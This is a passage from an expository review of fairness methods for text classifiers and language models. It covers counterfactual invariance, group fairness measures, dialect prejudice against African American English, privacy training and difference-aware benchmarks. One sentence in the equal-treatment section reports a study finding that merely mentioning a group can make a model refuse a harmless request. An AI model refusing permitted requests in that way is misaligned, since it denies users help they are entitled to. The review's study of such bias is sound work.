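In Civil Comments, though, the texts probably do differ. A heated quarrel can lead people both to mention gay people and to insult each other, so it is a common cause of Z and X⊥. The theorem assumes no such cause exists, and Veitch and colleagues name this assumption as the main limitation of their work. A classifier that counts insults and ignores identity terms would be invariant and would still flag more comments about gay people. The perfect classifier in the first table could be invariant and still miss demographic parity by 17 points.

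Veitch and colleagues suggest that one could treat counterfactual fairness as the basic requirement and use the diagram to choose the group measure. They leave open whether this is ethically sound.

### Penalties that match the diagram

The theorem also gives a training method that needs no counterfactual texts. A developer can penalise differences between groups in the distribution of predictions. Doing this across all texts pushes the classifier towards demographic parity, and doing it only among texts with the same label pushes it towards equalized odds.

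Veitch and colleagues tried both penalties with BERT. In one test, the label was the star rating of a clothing review, so the label caused the text. They added a meaningless suffix to "the" and "and", and made the suffix correlate with the rating. With the equalized odds penalty, changing the suffix reversed the predicted rating of 1.4% of the reviews. The lowest figure with the demographic parity penalty was 2.8%, and reaching it reduced accuracy.

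In a test with ordinary words, the classifier had to recognise reviews of clothing products regardless of sentiment. Using the demographic parity penalty made it more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives than using no penalty did. A developer who assumes the wrong causal diagram can therefore choose a fairness penalty that makes the model less invariant.

### Equal rates without invariance

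The theorem does not hold in reverse. A classifier can have equal rates without being invariant, because changes in its predictions can cancel out when they go in opposite directions. Suppose comments about gay and straight people are otherwise alike, and two classifiers each flag 20% of the comments about each group.

| What happens to a comment | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged whichever group it mentions | 20% | 0% |
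| Flagged only if it mentions gay people | 0% | 20% |
| Flagged only if it mentions straight people | 0% | 20% |
| Never flagged | 80% | 60% |

Classifier A is invariant, while B changes its decision on 40% of the comments. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, use a similar example to show how little one can learn about invariance from the group rates. If both classifiers flagged half of the comments, the group rates could be equal whether a change in Z altered none of the decisions, all of them, or any share in between. More generally, they prove that no set of independence conditions limits how often a change in Z alters a yes-or-no prediction.

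A developer can test a model by swapping words in a text, but nobody can run the same test by changing a person's sex. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies to a 2023 paper by Rosenblatt and Witter that treated counterfactual fairness and demographic parity as equivalent. Silva helped introduce counterfactual fairness. The counterexample can be applied to test results. Suppose an employer converts each applicant's result into the number of standard deviations above the average for the applicant's own sex. If the results follow a bell curve for each sex, men and women then have the same distribution of scores, so any cut-off satisfies demographic parity.

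How a man would have scored as a woman depends on the correlation ρ between people's actual results and the results they would have had as the other sex. If ρ is 1, a man who scored 1 would also have scored 1 as a woman. If ρ is 0.5, he would have scored 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.87. No data can reveal ρ, because nobody takes the test as both a man and a woman. Causally Fair Generation keeps people's ranks when it adjusts salaries, which in effect assumes that ρ is 1.

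Counterfactual fairness does not always imply demographic parity either. A counterfactually fair predictor can use a background factor that sex does not influence, such as age, and can therefore favour men if the men in the data are older. In other cases counterfactual fairness does imply demographic parity, but this is unwelcome. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) considers a university where sex influences which department people apply to. The university might admit men and women at equal rates within every department but admit women at a lower rate overall, because a larger share of them apply to competitive departments. If there is no confounder, counterfactual fairness requires equal overall rates, so this university violates it.

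Fawkes and Evans also prove that for almost all causal models with discrete variables, a classifier is invariant only if it uses nothing that Z influences. If gender influenced everything in a biography, an invariant classifier would have to make the same prediction for everyone. "Almost all" means that if a model's probabilities were picked at random, the chance of getting an exception would be zero. But developers can create exceptions deliberately, as they do when they mask identity terms. The result therefore matters less for swapping a single word than for asking what a woman's biography would have said if she had been a man.

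### Equal rewards for a language model's answers

Conditions on averages have the same weakness when a language model writes whole answers. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the pairs where the difference should not affect the answer. They did not require identical text, because two good answers can use different words.

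One study used reinforcement learning, in which a second model scores each answer and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the answers more helpful but widened the differences between groups, partly because the scoring model tended to give the same answer a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man.

One remedy adds a penalty of ½(μ − μ′)², where μ and μ′ are the average scores of the answers to the two prompts. These averages can match even when the answers differ in substance, and some answers still did differ. A stricter version rewrites each answer to fit the other group and compares the two scores under the same prompt, which cancels out the scoring model's tendency to score answers higher under one prompt. Three other language models gave this version's open-ended answers the highest ratings.

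Another remedy made the model's next-word probabilities similar for both prompts. It worked well on multiple-choice tests, but open-ended answers began alike and then diverged. All the remedies slowed the growth of group differences during training, but none prevented it.

### Equalized odds and stable accuracy

Where the label causes the text, equalized odds also makes a classifier more robust. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, consider what happens when the link between group and label changes, while people with a given group and label go on writing as before. They write the average loss on the new data as

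R = Σ P(y) [P(A = 0 | y) R(0, y) + P(A = 1 | y) R(1, y)]

where the sum runs over the labels y, and R(a, y) is the average loss for people in group a with label y. The overall frequency of each label stays the same, so only the weights P(A | y) change. If R(0, y) = R(1, y) for every label, the weights make no difference.

The simplest classifier in *Bias in Bios* recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons, so it recognised 68.6% of surgeons overall. If women were half of the surgeons, that overall rate would fall to 62.8%. A classifier that recognised 65% of male surgeons and 65% of female surgeons would have an overall rate of 65% regardless of the proportion of women.

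For yes-or-no decisions, R(a, y) is an error rate, so the reverse also holds, and accuracy stays the same under every such change only if the groups have equal error rates. Makar and D'Amour use scores and a loss that depends on confidence, so groups can have the same average loss with different scores. They therefore describe a near-equivalence: equalized odds guarantees a stable loss, and the best classifier with a stable loss satisfies equalized odds. That classifier violates demographic parity if the groups have different label rates.

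One test used chest X-rays, where both pneumonia and the patient's sex affect the image. In the training data, women made up 90% of the pneumonia patients and 10% of the healthy ones. An ordinary network relied on sex, and its performance fell quickly when the link between sex and pneumonia weakened or reversed. A demographic parity penalty made the network rely on sex in the opposite direction.

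A penalty based directly on equalized odds helped, but a weighted penalty from robustness research did better on both fairness and stability. The direct penalty has to compare men and women separately among healthy and ill patients, in batches of 64 images. A typical batch would have had about 19 images of pneumonia, only two of them from men. The robustness method produced equal error rates more reliably than the method designed for fairness, which is good evidence for the argument, although it comes from images rather than text.

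### Measurement error and two kinds of selection

*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) extends the theorem to calibration and links three sources of bias with three fairness measures. The third column of the table adds an equivalent for text.

| Source of bias | Their example | Equivalent for text | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
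| Measurement error | Police record more of the crimes that one racial group commits | Raters label harmless comments about one group toxic | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the label | Patients get lab tests depending on illness and social status | Moderators archive toxic comments more often when they concern one group | Equalized odds |
| Selection on the predictors | A bank has data only on its customers, who differ in finances and group | A researcher searches for certain phrases, and searches harder for one group | Calibration |

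In each case, Anthis and Veitch prove that a classifier is invariant if and only if it satisfies the measure. They assume that causal effects never cancel out exactly, which rules out classifiers like B and explains the apparent contradiction with Fawkes and Evans. This assumption is reasonable for a classifier that happens to have equal rates, but much less so for one that a developer has trained to have them, since making the effects cancel is an easy way to meet that target. The X-ray network did something similar when it relied on sex in the opposite direction.

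Anthis and Veitch tested the theory on income data by adding an invented group and then each bias in turn. Their invariant predictor averages an ordinary model's predictions over both groups:

f(X) = P(A = 0) g(X, 0) + P(A = 1) g(X, 1)

Here g is the ordinary model, which uses group membership as well as the other data. The table shows the differences between groups in percentage points.

| Source of bias | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
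|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.1 | 9.1 | −81.6 |
| Selection on the label | 13.2 | −0.2 | 22.3 |
| Selection on the predictors | 14.3 | 7.9 | 0.4 |

In each row, only the gap that should be zero is zero. A developer who checked only calibration in the first row would see a gap of over 80 points and reject an invariant model.

### Accuracy in an unbiased population

If the training data are biased, high accuracy on similar data is the wrong goal. Anthis and Veitch prove that if the association is purely spurious, the best invariant model is the most accurate of all models in a population without the selection. If the selection is on the label, the label must also be equally common in both populations. There is no such guarantee for measurement error, because the model learns from wrong labels.

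| Source of bias | Ordinary, biased data | Invariant, biased data | Ordinary, unbiased data | Invariant, unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 82.8% | 77.0% | 80.3% | 82.0% |
| Selection on the label | 87.7% | 86.1% | 85.7% | 86.6% |
| Selection on the predictors | 86.6% | 86.6% | 87.0% | 87.0% |

Invariance raised accuracy on unbiased data by at most 1.7 points. With measurement error, the invariant model was still almost five points less accurate than a model trained on correct labels, which reached 86.7%.

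"Unbiased" also has a narrow meaning here, namely that group and label are independent in the target population. Suppose nurses write a particular biography nine times as often as surgeons do. If the two professions are equally large and have the same share of women, the writer is a nurse with 90% probability, whether man or woman. On the first imagined recruitment site, where most nurses are women and most surgeons are men, the probability is 98% for a woman and 51% for a man. The invariant model is the most accurate for a labour market without segregation, but not for that site.

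Veitch and colleagues have a related result for developers who don't know which population they will face. If the association is purely spurious and every group occurs with more than one label, the best invariant classifier has the lowest possible worst-case loss across all populations with the same causal diagram and overall label frequencies. This is probably the strongest theoretical reason to expect one method to improve both robustness and fairness.

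### Features connected with both group and label

A slur against gay people is connected with both Z and Y, because it occurs in comments that are toxic and about gay people. Suppose that half of all comments are toxic, that half of the toxic comments and half of the non-toxic ones are about gay people, and that the slur appears in every toxic comment about gay people and nowhere else. With no other information, an invariant classifier must ignore the slur and guess, so it is right half the time. A classifier that flags the slur is right 75% of the time, and the slur remains a reliable sign of toxicity in every population. The association is not purely spurious, and invariance is no longer the best policy even in the worst case.

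The classifier that flags the slur catches all the abuse of gay people and none of the other abuse, so it violates equalized odds. The invariant classifier treats the groups equally because it catches no abuse of either.

### When gender influences occupation

The diagram for biographies assumes that gender and occupation are associated only through confounding or selection. But if gender influences occupation, it also influences the text. If a woman who is a nurse had been a man, she might have become a surgeon and had a surgeon's biography. An invariant classifier would have to make the same prediction for both biographies, so it could hardly use the words that reveal an occupation. It would also satisfy demographic parity instead of equalized odds.

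A developer can avoid this by letting Z stand for the pronoun. Gender is then a confounder that influences both the pronoun and the occupation, and the diagram fits again. However, gender also influences other details, such as hobbies. If a classifier ignores pronouns but treats football as a sign that someone is a surgeon, it may recognise a smaller share of male nurses than of female nurses. It would then violate equalized odds even though it is invariant to the pronoun. The theorem gives a guarantee only if men and women in the same occupation write alike apart from the pronoun.

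Who gets into the dataset matters too. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, examine law school admissions, a standard example in research on counterfactual fairness. Researchers usually model admissions by assuming that, if the male applicants had been women, they would have resembled the female applicants. But some of those men might never have taken the entrance test as women.

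They also imagine a disability that halves the time a person can study. Someone who applies to law school despite this disability is probably exceptional, and would have had outstanding grades without it. But the usual models predict that this person would have been an average applicant without the disability. A predictor based on these models counts as counterfactually fair but adjusts too little for the disability.

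### Data that fit more than one diagram

All of these guarantees require the correct causal diagram, which isn't obvious for toxicity. The text causes the label if Y is the rater's verdict, but the label causes the text if Y is whether the writer meant to insult someone. The comments and the recorded labels can be identical in both cases.

Hardt and colleagues show that data alone may not settle the question. They construct two situations in which a lender or insurer predicts an outcome. In one, the best score combines driving record with group, which amounts to profiling. In the other, the best score uses only wealth, which is correlated with group. With suitable numbers, outcome, group and score have the same joint distribution in both situations, so no test based on these three variables can distinguish the two. Even adding data on driving record and wealth would not be enough without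 assumptions about what causes what. For toxicity labels, a developer would have to find out whether raters judged comments about different groups by the same standard.

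## Unequal errors for the people who write the text

Raters may also judge people differently because of how they write. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) gave Perspective two sentences with the same meaning. "I saw him yesterday" scored 0.06 for toxicity, and "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 0.95. The second sentence is in African American English (AAE), a variety of English common among Black Americans, though not all of them use it. Speakers of AAE understand the sentence as harmless.

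A classifier can therefore be unfair to the people a text mentions or to the people who write it. Most of the robustness experiments in the previous sections tested fairness to the people mentioned, partly because datasets such as Civil Comments do not identify the writers.

Swapping identity terms cannot reveal unfairness to writers, because a swap changes the group mentioned in the text but not the writer's style. Suppose a classifier gives every identity term a weight of zero but flags 20% of harmless posts in African American English and 5% of other harmless posts. Its swap gap is zero, because swapping the terms doesn't change its scores. To find the fault, a developer has to know who wrote the posts or which dialect they are in, or rewrite whole posts in another dialect.

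### Annotators who mark a dialect as offensive

Sap and colleagues looked for this fault in two sets of tweets that researchers often use to train hate speech detectors. They used a statistical model to estimate each tweet's dialect from its words. AAE had a correlation of 0.42 with the raters' "offensive" label in the first dataset and 0.35 with their "abusive" label in the second. Classifiers trained on these labels made the following errors.

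| Tweets | First dataset, accuracy | Wrongly flagged as offensive | Second dataset, accuracy | Wrongly flagged as abusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | 94.3% | 46.3% | 81.4% | 26.0% |
| White-aligned English | 87.5% | 9.0% | 82.7% | 4.5% |

In the first dataset, the classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets even though it wrongly flagged almost half of those that raters had not marked offensive. Raters had marked 77% of the whole dataset offensive, and presumably an even larger share of the AAE tweets, so a classifier could do well on them by flagging nearly everything. A developer who compared only accuracy would conclude that the classifier favoured AAE speakers.

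The first classifier also gave "offensive" an average probability of 20.0% on tweets by authors who reported being Black, compared with 13.5% for white authors. This comparison doesn't require raters' labels for those tweets, but it assumes that the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average, which Sap and colleagues acknowledge they could not verify.

They then tested whether the raters were part of the cause. Crowd workers judged 1,351 tweets. Some saw a note about each tweet's dialect, and others were asked to consider the author's likely race. Among workers given neither, 42.5% of answers said that an AAE tweet could offend someone, compared with 33.1% with the note about dialect and 30.1% with the prompt about race. Some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, but the tweets were the same, so at least part of the association came from how people read them.

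### Why a method that seeks stability keeps this bias

Suppose a forum has 1,000 posts in AAE and 1,000 in other English, and 100 of each are truly offensive. The raters mark all of these as offensive, along with 20% of the harmless AAE posts and 5% of the other harmless posts.

| Posts | Truly offensive | Harmless but marked offensive | Total marked offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | 100 | 180 | 280 |
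| Other English | 100 | 45 | 145 |

A classifier that reproduces every recorded label appears to make no errors, so it satisfies equalized odds when measured against those labels. But it flags harmless AAE posts four times as often as other harmless posts. A classifier that was always correct would flag 100 posts in each dialect, but the recorded labels would count it as wrong on 225 of the 2,000 posts.

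If a second forum's raters have the same habits, dialect predicts the label equally well on both forums, so invariant risk minimization doesn't penalize a model for relying on dialect. Group DRO doesn't help either, because it also treats the labels as correct. Higher worst-group accuracy can mean that the model reproduces the raters' mistakes more closely.

Adding a forum with different raters would help invariant risk minimization. If its raters marked 5% of harmless posts in each dialect as offensive, dialect would not predict the label there, and the association between the two would no longer be stable across forums. Posts from a different website would not help if the raters had the same bias. The raters of existing datasets may not differ enough. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found bias against AAE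 in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

### Debiasing the model or correcting the labels

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tried several robustness methods on the second of Sap and colleagues' datasets. One method, similar to product of experts, trains RoBERTa alongside a small model that sees only a tweet's estimated dialect. Another keeps only the hardest third of the training tweets, those where an earlier model had little confidence in the recorded label. This assumes that easy examples are more likely to contain shortcuts.

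They also tried correcting the labels. They used GPT-3 to translate AAE tweets into white-aligned English, and if a classifier judged the translation of a tweet labelled toxic to be harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets labelled toxic. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% of them on average.

The table shows the share of tweets that each classifier flagged. The last two columns cover tweets by authors who had reported their race.

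| Training | Harmless, with identity terms | Harmless, in AAE | All tweets by Black authors | All tweets by white authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.2% | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| With a dialect-only model | Not reported | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Random third of the data | 9.3% | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% |
| Hardest third of the data | 6.3% | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Corrected labels | Not reported | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

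The row for the hardest third shows that an improvement for the people mentioned in tweets can carry over poorly to the people who write them. False positives fell by 39% for tweets with identity terms and by 19% for tweets in AAE. The classifier also flagged fewer tweets by both Black and white authors, but the gap between their rates barely changed, so the ratio rose from 1.74 to 1.84.

Correcting the labels reduced the gap from 5.4 percentage points to 3.7, more than any other method, but left a ratio of 1.53. The F1 score fell from 92.3 to 91.6, though some of that fall may be misleading because the test labels contain the same bias as the original training labels. Zhou and colleagues offer the relabelling only as a demonstration and warn against using it in practice, since GPT-3 was probably trained on little AAE and can add toxic language. They recommend employing raters who speak the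 dialect.

### Dialect prejudice in language models

A language model can learn a bias against a dialect without any toxicity labels. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, with a method they call matched guise probing. It imitates experiments in which people listen to speakers of two dialects and judge their character.

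The models received tweets in AAE, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", or in Standard American English. The prompt then asked what the speaker was like. For a pair of tweets with the same meaning, one can measure the association between AAE and a word x by the average of

log [ P(x | AAE version) / P(x | standard version) ]

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.002 after the AAE version and 0.001 after the standard one, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. The score would be zero if dialect had no effect on the model's probabilities.

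The models associated AAE with words such as "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", and matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they returned guilty verdicts for 68.7% of defendants who wrote in AAE and 62.1% of those who wrote in Standard English. When the defendants were guilty of murder, the models sentenced 27.7% of the AAE writers to death, compared with 22.8% of the Standard English writers. No court would decide a case this way, but the same bias could affect a program that screens job applicants' social media posts.

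People usually test for bias by naming a group in the prompt, and most of the models were positive about African Americans when tested this way. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the words associated with African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For speakers of AAE, it only changed from −1.15 to −1.03, which could be chance.

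Unfamiliarity with the dialect does not fully explain the results, since larger models predicted AAE text better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. Comparisons with texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not explain the results either.

### What newer models show

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models and GPT-5 Mini on 350 Wikipedia texts in seven dialects, each paired with a standard German version. All the models associated dialect writers with negative traits, and their decisions reflected this. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, consistently recommended jobs that need less education. In surveys, Germans describe dialect speakers as friendly, but the models associated them with unfriendliness.

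Naming the dialect made the bias worse. This seems to contradict Hofmann and colleagues, but they named a race, not a dialect, and developers may have trained models to speak well of racial groups but not of dialects. Even when a race is named, models may not always speak well of it. In *Aligning to What?* (2025), which uses matched guise probing to study the limits of training on human feedback, every model was negative about African Americans when the prompt named them.

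In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate tweets for 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated tweets in African American English (AAE) worse than versions of the same tweets in standard English, and the gap grew when a model saw both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average gap, measured in standard deviations, rose by 52%. A test that presents one text at a time may therefore underestimate the bias of a system that ranks job applicants against each other.

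They also trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard one. This applies Garg and colleagues' idea to dialect instead of identity terms. The difference shrank for half of the traits when the model rated tweets separately, but for only four of the 12 when it compared them. So even when training directly targets the writer's dialect, the benefit may not carry over to a different form of the same task.

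The largest recent comparison, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), used 17,479 tweets in AAE. Gemini translated each tweet into Standard English and then back into AAE, producing a paraphrase in the original dialect. Six open models labelled the sentiment of all three versions. When a model gave both AAE versions the same label, it labelled the Standard English version differently 13% to 48% of the time, depending on the model.

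The higher figures probably overstate the effect of dialect. The published results imply that Llama 3.1 70B gave the two AAE versions the same label only about 53% of the time, and the original and the standard version the same label 47% of the time, so most of its disagreement was general inconsistency. The effect of dialect is clearer for Gemma 3 27B, where the figures are about 97% and 85%. Adding a direction for AAE to the models' internal representations raised agreement between dialects by 4 to 14 points, but to no more than 86% in any model.

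All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

### Scarce data and varied spelling

Writers can also get worse results because a model was trained on too little text like theirs. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites an estimate that African American Language makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because automatic filters for quality and toxicity remove it. The paper also cites a finding that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, are about 4% less accurate on such text.

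Even a proportionate share of the data may not be enough. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard mention writers with dyslexia, who spell words in more ways than other people do. If one group always spells "definitely" correctly and another divides its use equally among five spellings, each of the second group's spellings appears a fifth as often in the data. A classifier then needs about five times as much text from that group to learn the word equally well. This example involves no spurious correlation between a feature and the label for a robustness method to remove.

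### Privacy training and small groups

Some training choices make scarcity matter more. Differential privacy, for example, limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. For two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, a training method M must satisfy

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

for every set S of possible models, where δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. With ε = 1, one record can multiply the probability of a result by at most about 2.7. With ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the protection is much weaker.

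The usual method limits how far each example can move the model's weights and adds random noise to the total. Suppose 1,000 texts by younger writers and 10 by older ones can each move a weight by at most 1, and the noise is typically about 50. A pattern in the younger writers' texts can move the weight by up to 1,000, which the noise barely affects, but a pattern in the older writers' texts can move it by at most 10, which is too little to stand out from the noise.

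Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation*, tested this on five datasets. In the three text datasets, the groups were writers divided by age and gender. The table shows results for their photograph dataset, where the groups combine hair colour and gender, and for a set of blog posts. The gap is the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest scores, in percentage points of accuracy for photographs and of F1 for blogs. Strict privacy means an ε of about 1.

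| Task and training | Gap, no privacy | Gap, strict privacy | Overall, no privacy | Overall, strict privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, ordinary | 55.6 | 77.0 | 95.4 | 93.2 |
| Hair colour, group DRO | 51.4 | 5.6 | 95.3 | 87.3 |
| Blog topic, ordinary | 10.8 | 13.6 | 69.9 | 64.8 |
| Blog topic, group DRO | 7.8 | 7.7 | 69.2 | 63.0 |

Privacy widened the gaps after ordinary training, as expected. With group DRO, Hansen and colleagues report that privacy narrowed the gaps in four of the five datasets. They suggest the random noise acts like the penalty on large weights that group DRO needs in large networks.

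The reversal is large for photographs, but the change for blogs, from 7.8 to 7.7, is negligible. Performance can also fall sharply. On American product reviews, strict privacy with group DRO reduced the F1 score from 89.9 to 34.2, compared with 66.6 after ordinary training. The exception among the five datasets was a task of predicting share price volatility from recordings of company executives, where privacy widened the gap between men and women under both methods. Hansen and colleagues also tried invariant risk minimization, which performed much worse than group DRO.

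*FairLex* (Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues, 2022) tested robust training more broadly, on legal texts from the Council of Europe, the United States, Switzerland and China, and compared results across groups defined by gender, age, region, language and area of law. None of the methods consistently narrowed the gaps between groups. Many of these groups describe the parties to a case rather than the writer of the text, so the benchmark tests more than fairness to writers.

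### Whether one kind of fairness brings another

Researchers often measure how strongly a model associates a group with certain words, such as women with nursing, and assume that weakening these associations will make the model fairer to that group. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) argue in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* that this follows only if people use the words for their own group more often than others do, or use them differently.

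They imagine four groups, who live in the north, east, west and south. People never mention their own region, but southerners use "northern" as a complaint in a quarter of their remarks. A sentiment classifier learns that the word is negative. If a developer removes this association to be fair to northerners, the classifier can only guess the sentiment of a quarter of southerners' remarks. It becomes no more accurate on northerners' remarks, because they never use the word.

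Cabello and colleagues cite a study in which the names of male pop stars were among the best signs that a Chinese social media user was a young woman. Correcting the associations of those names would mainly affect how well a model works for their fans.

They then compared association and performance in 13 language models, including several versions of BERT and RoBERTa. They measured in three ways how strongly each model associated "he" and "she" with 60 occupations. To test performance, they had the models predict missing words in sentences that men and women had already filled in. They measured the gap between men and women in two ways, by how often a model's first guess matched the person's word and by how highly the model ranked that word.

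Cabello and colleagues report only the signs of the correlations, but their published scores are enough to calculate the sizes. A positive figure in the table means that models with stronger associations had larger gaps.

| Measure of association | Correlation with the gap in first guesses | Correlation with the gap in ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the probability of "he" and "she" | −0.04 | 0.05 |
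| Similarity of words without context | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Similarity of words in a sentence | −0.03 | −0.15 |

Five of the six figures are close to zero, which supports the claim that a developer can't use one kind of measure in place of the other. A figure as large as the exception, 0.61, would occur by chance less than 5% of the time in a single comparison, but it is less surprising among six. With only 13 models, the experiment could also have missed a moderate relationship. The gaps in first guesses were also small, at most 1.6 percentage points, so the models differed little in what the associations were supposed to predict.

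Removing information about writers' gender or race from a model's internal representation may not make the model fairer to them. Cabello and colleagues cite Shen and colleagues (2022), who found no correlation between how easily a classifier could detect such attributes and how equally the model performed across groups. A developer who has removed the attribute therefore still has to measure the errors for each group.

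Reclaimed slurs are an exception to the distinction between writers and the people they mention, because people who call themselves "queer" are both. A toxicity classifier that relied less on the word might flag fewer of their posts. Cabello and colleagues doubt that this would help much, since a model's representation of a slur reflects how the majority uses it. Zhou and colleagues' results are consistent with that doubt but don't settle it. Their ordinary classifier flagged 86% of the harmless tweets containing reclaimed slurs, and the most successful method still flagged 71%, but these percentages suggest that the test set contained only 14 such tweets.

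## Tasks in which fair treatment depends on group differences

A reclaimed slur can be an insult from one writer and a self-description from another, so a moderator who treats the two posts alike will get one of them wrong. The argument from robustness to fairness does not account for such cases, because its last step relies on the assumption that a fair model gives the same answer whichever group is involved. Giving the same answer is a reasonable aim for a classifier that judges whether a film festival announcement is rude, but people now ask language models about law, medicine and hiring, where the right answer sometimes depends on the group.

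### The case for equal treatment

Most of the methods described so far are based on formal equality, which means treating people alike regardless of race, sex or religion. Formal equality is attractive mainly because it guards against arbitrary discrimination. A model that has to determine when group membership matters will sometimes get it wrong and treat someone worse because of their group, an error that a model cannot make if it ignores group membership.

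It is easy to find cases in which a model would do better to ignore a person's group. Demir and colleagues asked one of their trained models about the role of a male change management executive and about the role of a female one. The model said that the man aligns change with business strategy, while the woman leads change "with a focus on gender inclusivity and equality" and looks for gender barriers in every project. Neither question had mentioned inclusion. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) cites studies in which users from different groups received answers that differed in factual accuracy. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that merely mentioning a group can make a model refuse a harmless request, much as the word "gay" raised the scores that the first toxicity classifiers gave to harmless comments.

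Developers can also test equal treatment easily with identity swaps, without knowing any history or settling a moral dispute. Equal treatment fits much of the law, including the ban on disparate treatment. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down affirmative action in university admissions.

### Where ignoring groups gives a wrong answer

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that treating groups the same is right in some cases but that researchers have made it a general rule. Some of the resulting errors are factual. The military draft in the United States applies to men but not to women, so a model that gives the same answer for both is wrong. In January 2025 they asked Google's Gemini to suggest actors, without relying on stereotypes, to play the last emperor of China, and its first suggestion was the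 British actor Benedict Cumberbatch.

They also draw on a long-standing critique of "colour-blindness", the view that institutions should ignore race. The critics argue that if an institution ignores past discrimination, people will more readily attribute today's gaps between groups to the groups themselves than to that discrimination.

Tests of equal treatment can be too strict. DiscrimEval, a set of questions about decisions such as loans and job offers, also counts a model as biased if its advice about going on a date depends on the other person's age or gender. Ignoring group membership can also do harm. Wang and colleagues cite medical research in which models that ignored race were worse at correcting for racial disparities.

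### Measuring difference awareness

Whether a model should distinguish between groups depends on the kind of question. Wang and colleagues sort fairness tests into three kinds, including descriptive and normative tests. Descriptive tests cover facts, such as whether Togo or Sierra Leone had a higher percentage of Christians in 2010. Normative tests cover what people ought to do, so their makers should state the value on which the answers rest.

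A correlation test measures a model's associations, for instance by having it complete "The woman worked as". The test does not establish whether the answers should match the world as it is or as it should be. A low score is hard to interpret. Associating women with shopping may seem harmful, but a model that has not learned the association cannot recognise the stereotype.

Researchers who reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models concluded that a model could score perfectly on 32 of them by ignoring groups. Their table counts 32 of 40 components, because three benchmarks have parts of different kinds. Over half were correlation tests.

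Their own suite has eight benchmarks with 2,000 questions each. The four descriptive ones cover religious populations, occupations, American law and asylum claims. The four normative ones cover stereotyped assumptions, offensive statements, affirmative action and cultural appropriation. In each benchmark, half of the questions require the model to distinguish between two groups, and half require it to treat them the same. The model chooses the first group, the second group or neither.

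In the questions that call for a distinction, let A be the number of times the model picks the right group, B the number of times it picks the wrong group, and C the number of times it treats them the same. In the other questions, let D and E be the numbers of times it picks one group or the other, when it should have treated them the same. Then

difference awareness = A / (A + B + C)

contextual awareness = A / (A + D + E)

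Difference awareness is the share of real differences that the model recognises. Contextual awareness falls when the model also distinguishes between groups where it should not. Random guessing scores one third on both measures. Four hypothetical models show why a developer needs both measures.

| Model | Difference awareness | Contextual awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 1 | 1 |
| Treats groups the same in every question | 0 | Undefined (0/0) |
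| Finds every real difference, but also picks a group in every other question | 1 | 0.5 |
| Finds a tenth of the real differences and otherwise treats groups the same | 0.1 | 1 |

The second row shows the model a developer would get by applying the argument from robustness to every task. Its answers never depend on the group, and it gets none of the 8,000 questions about real differences right.

### A headscarf and a management job

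In one of the legal questions, a clothing shop bans employees from wearing anything on their heads, and the model must say which the shop might refuse to let an applicant wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. Title VII requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice, which includes wearing a hijab but not normally a baseball cap. The shop can therefore refuse the cap but cannot simply apply its ban to the hijab, and a model that treats the two alike misstates the law.

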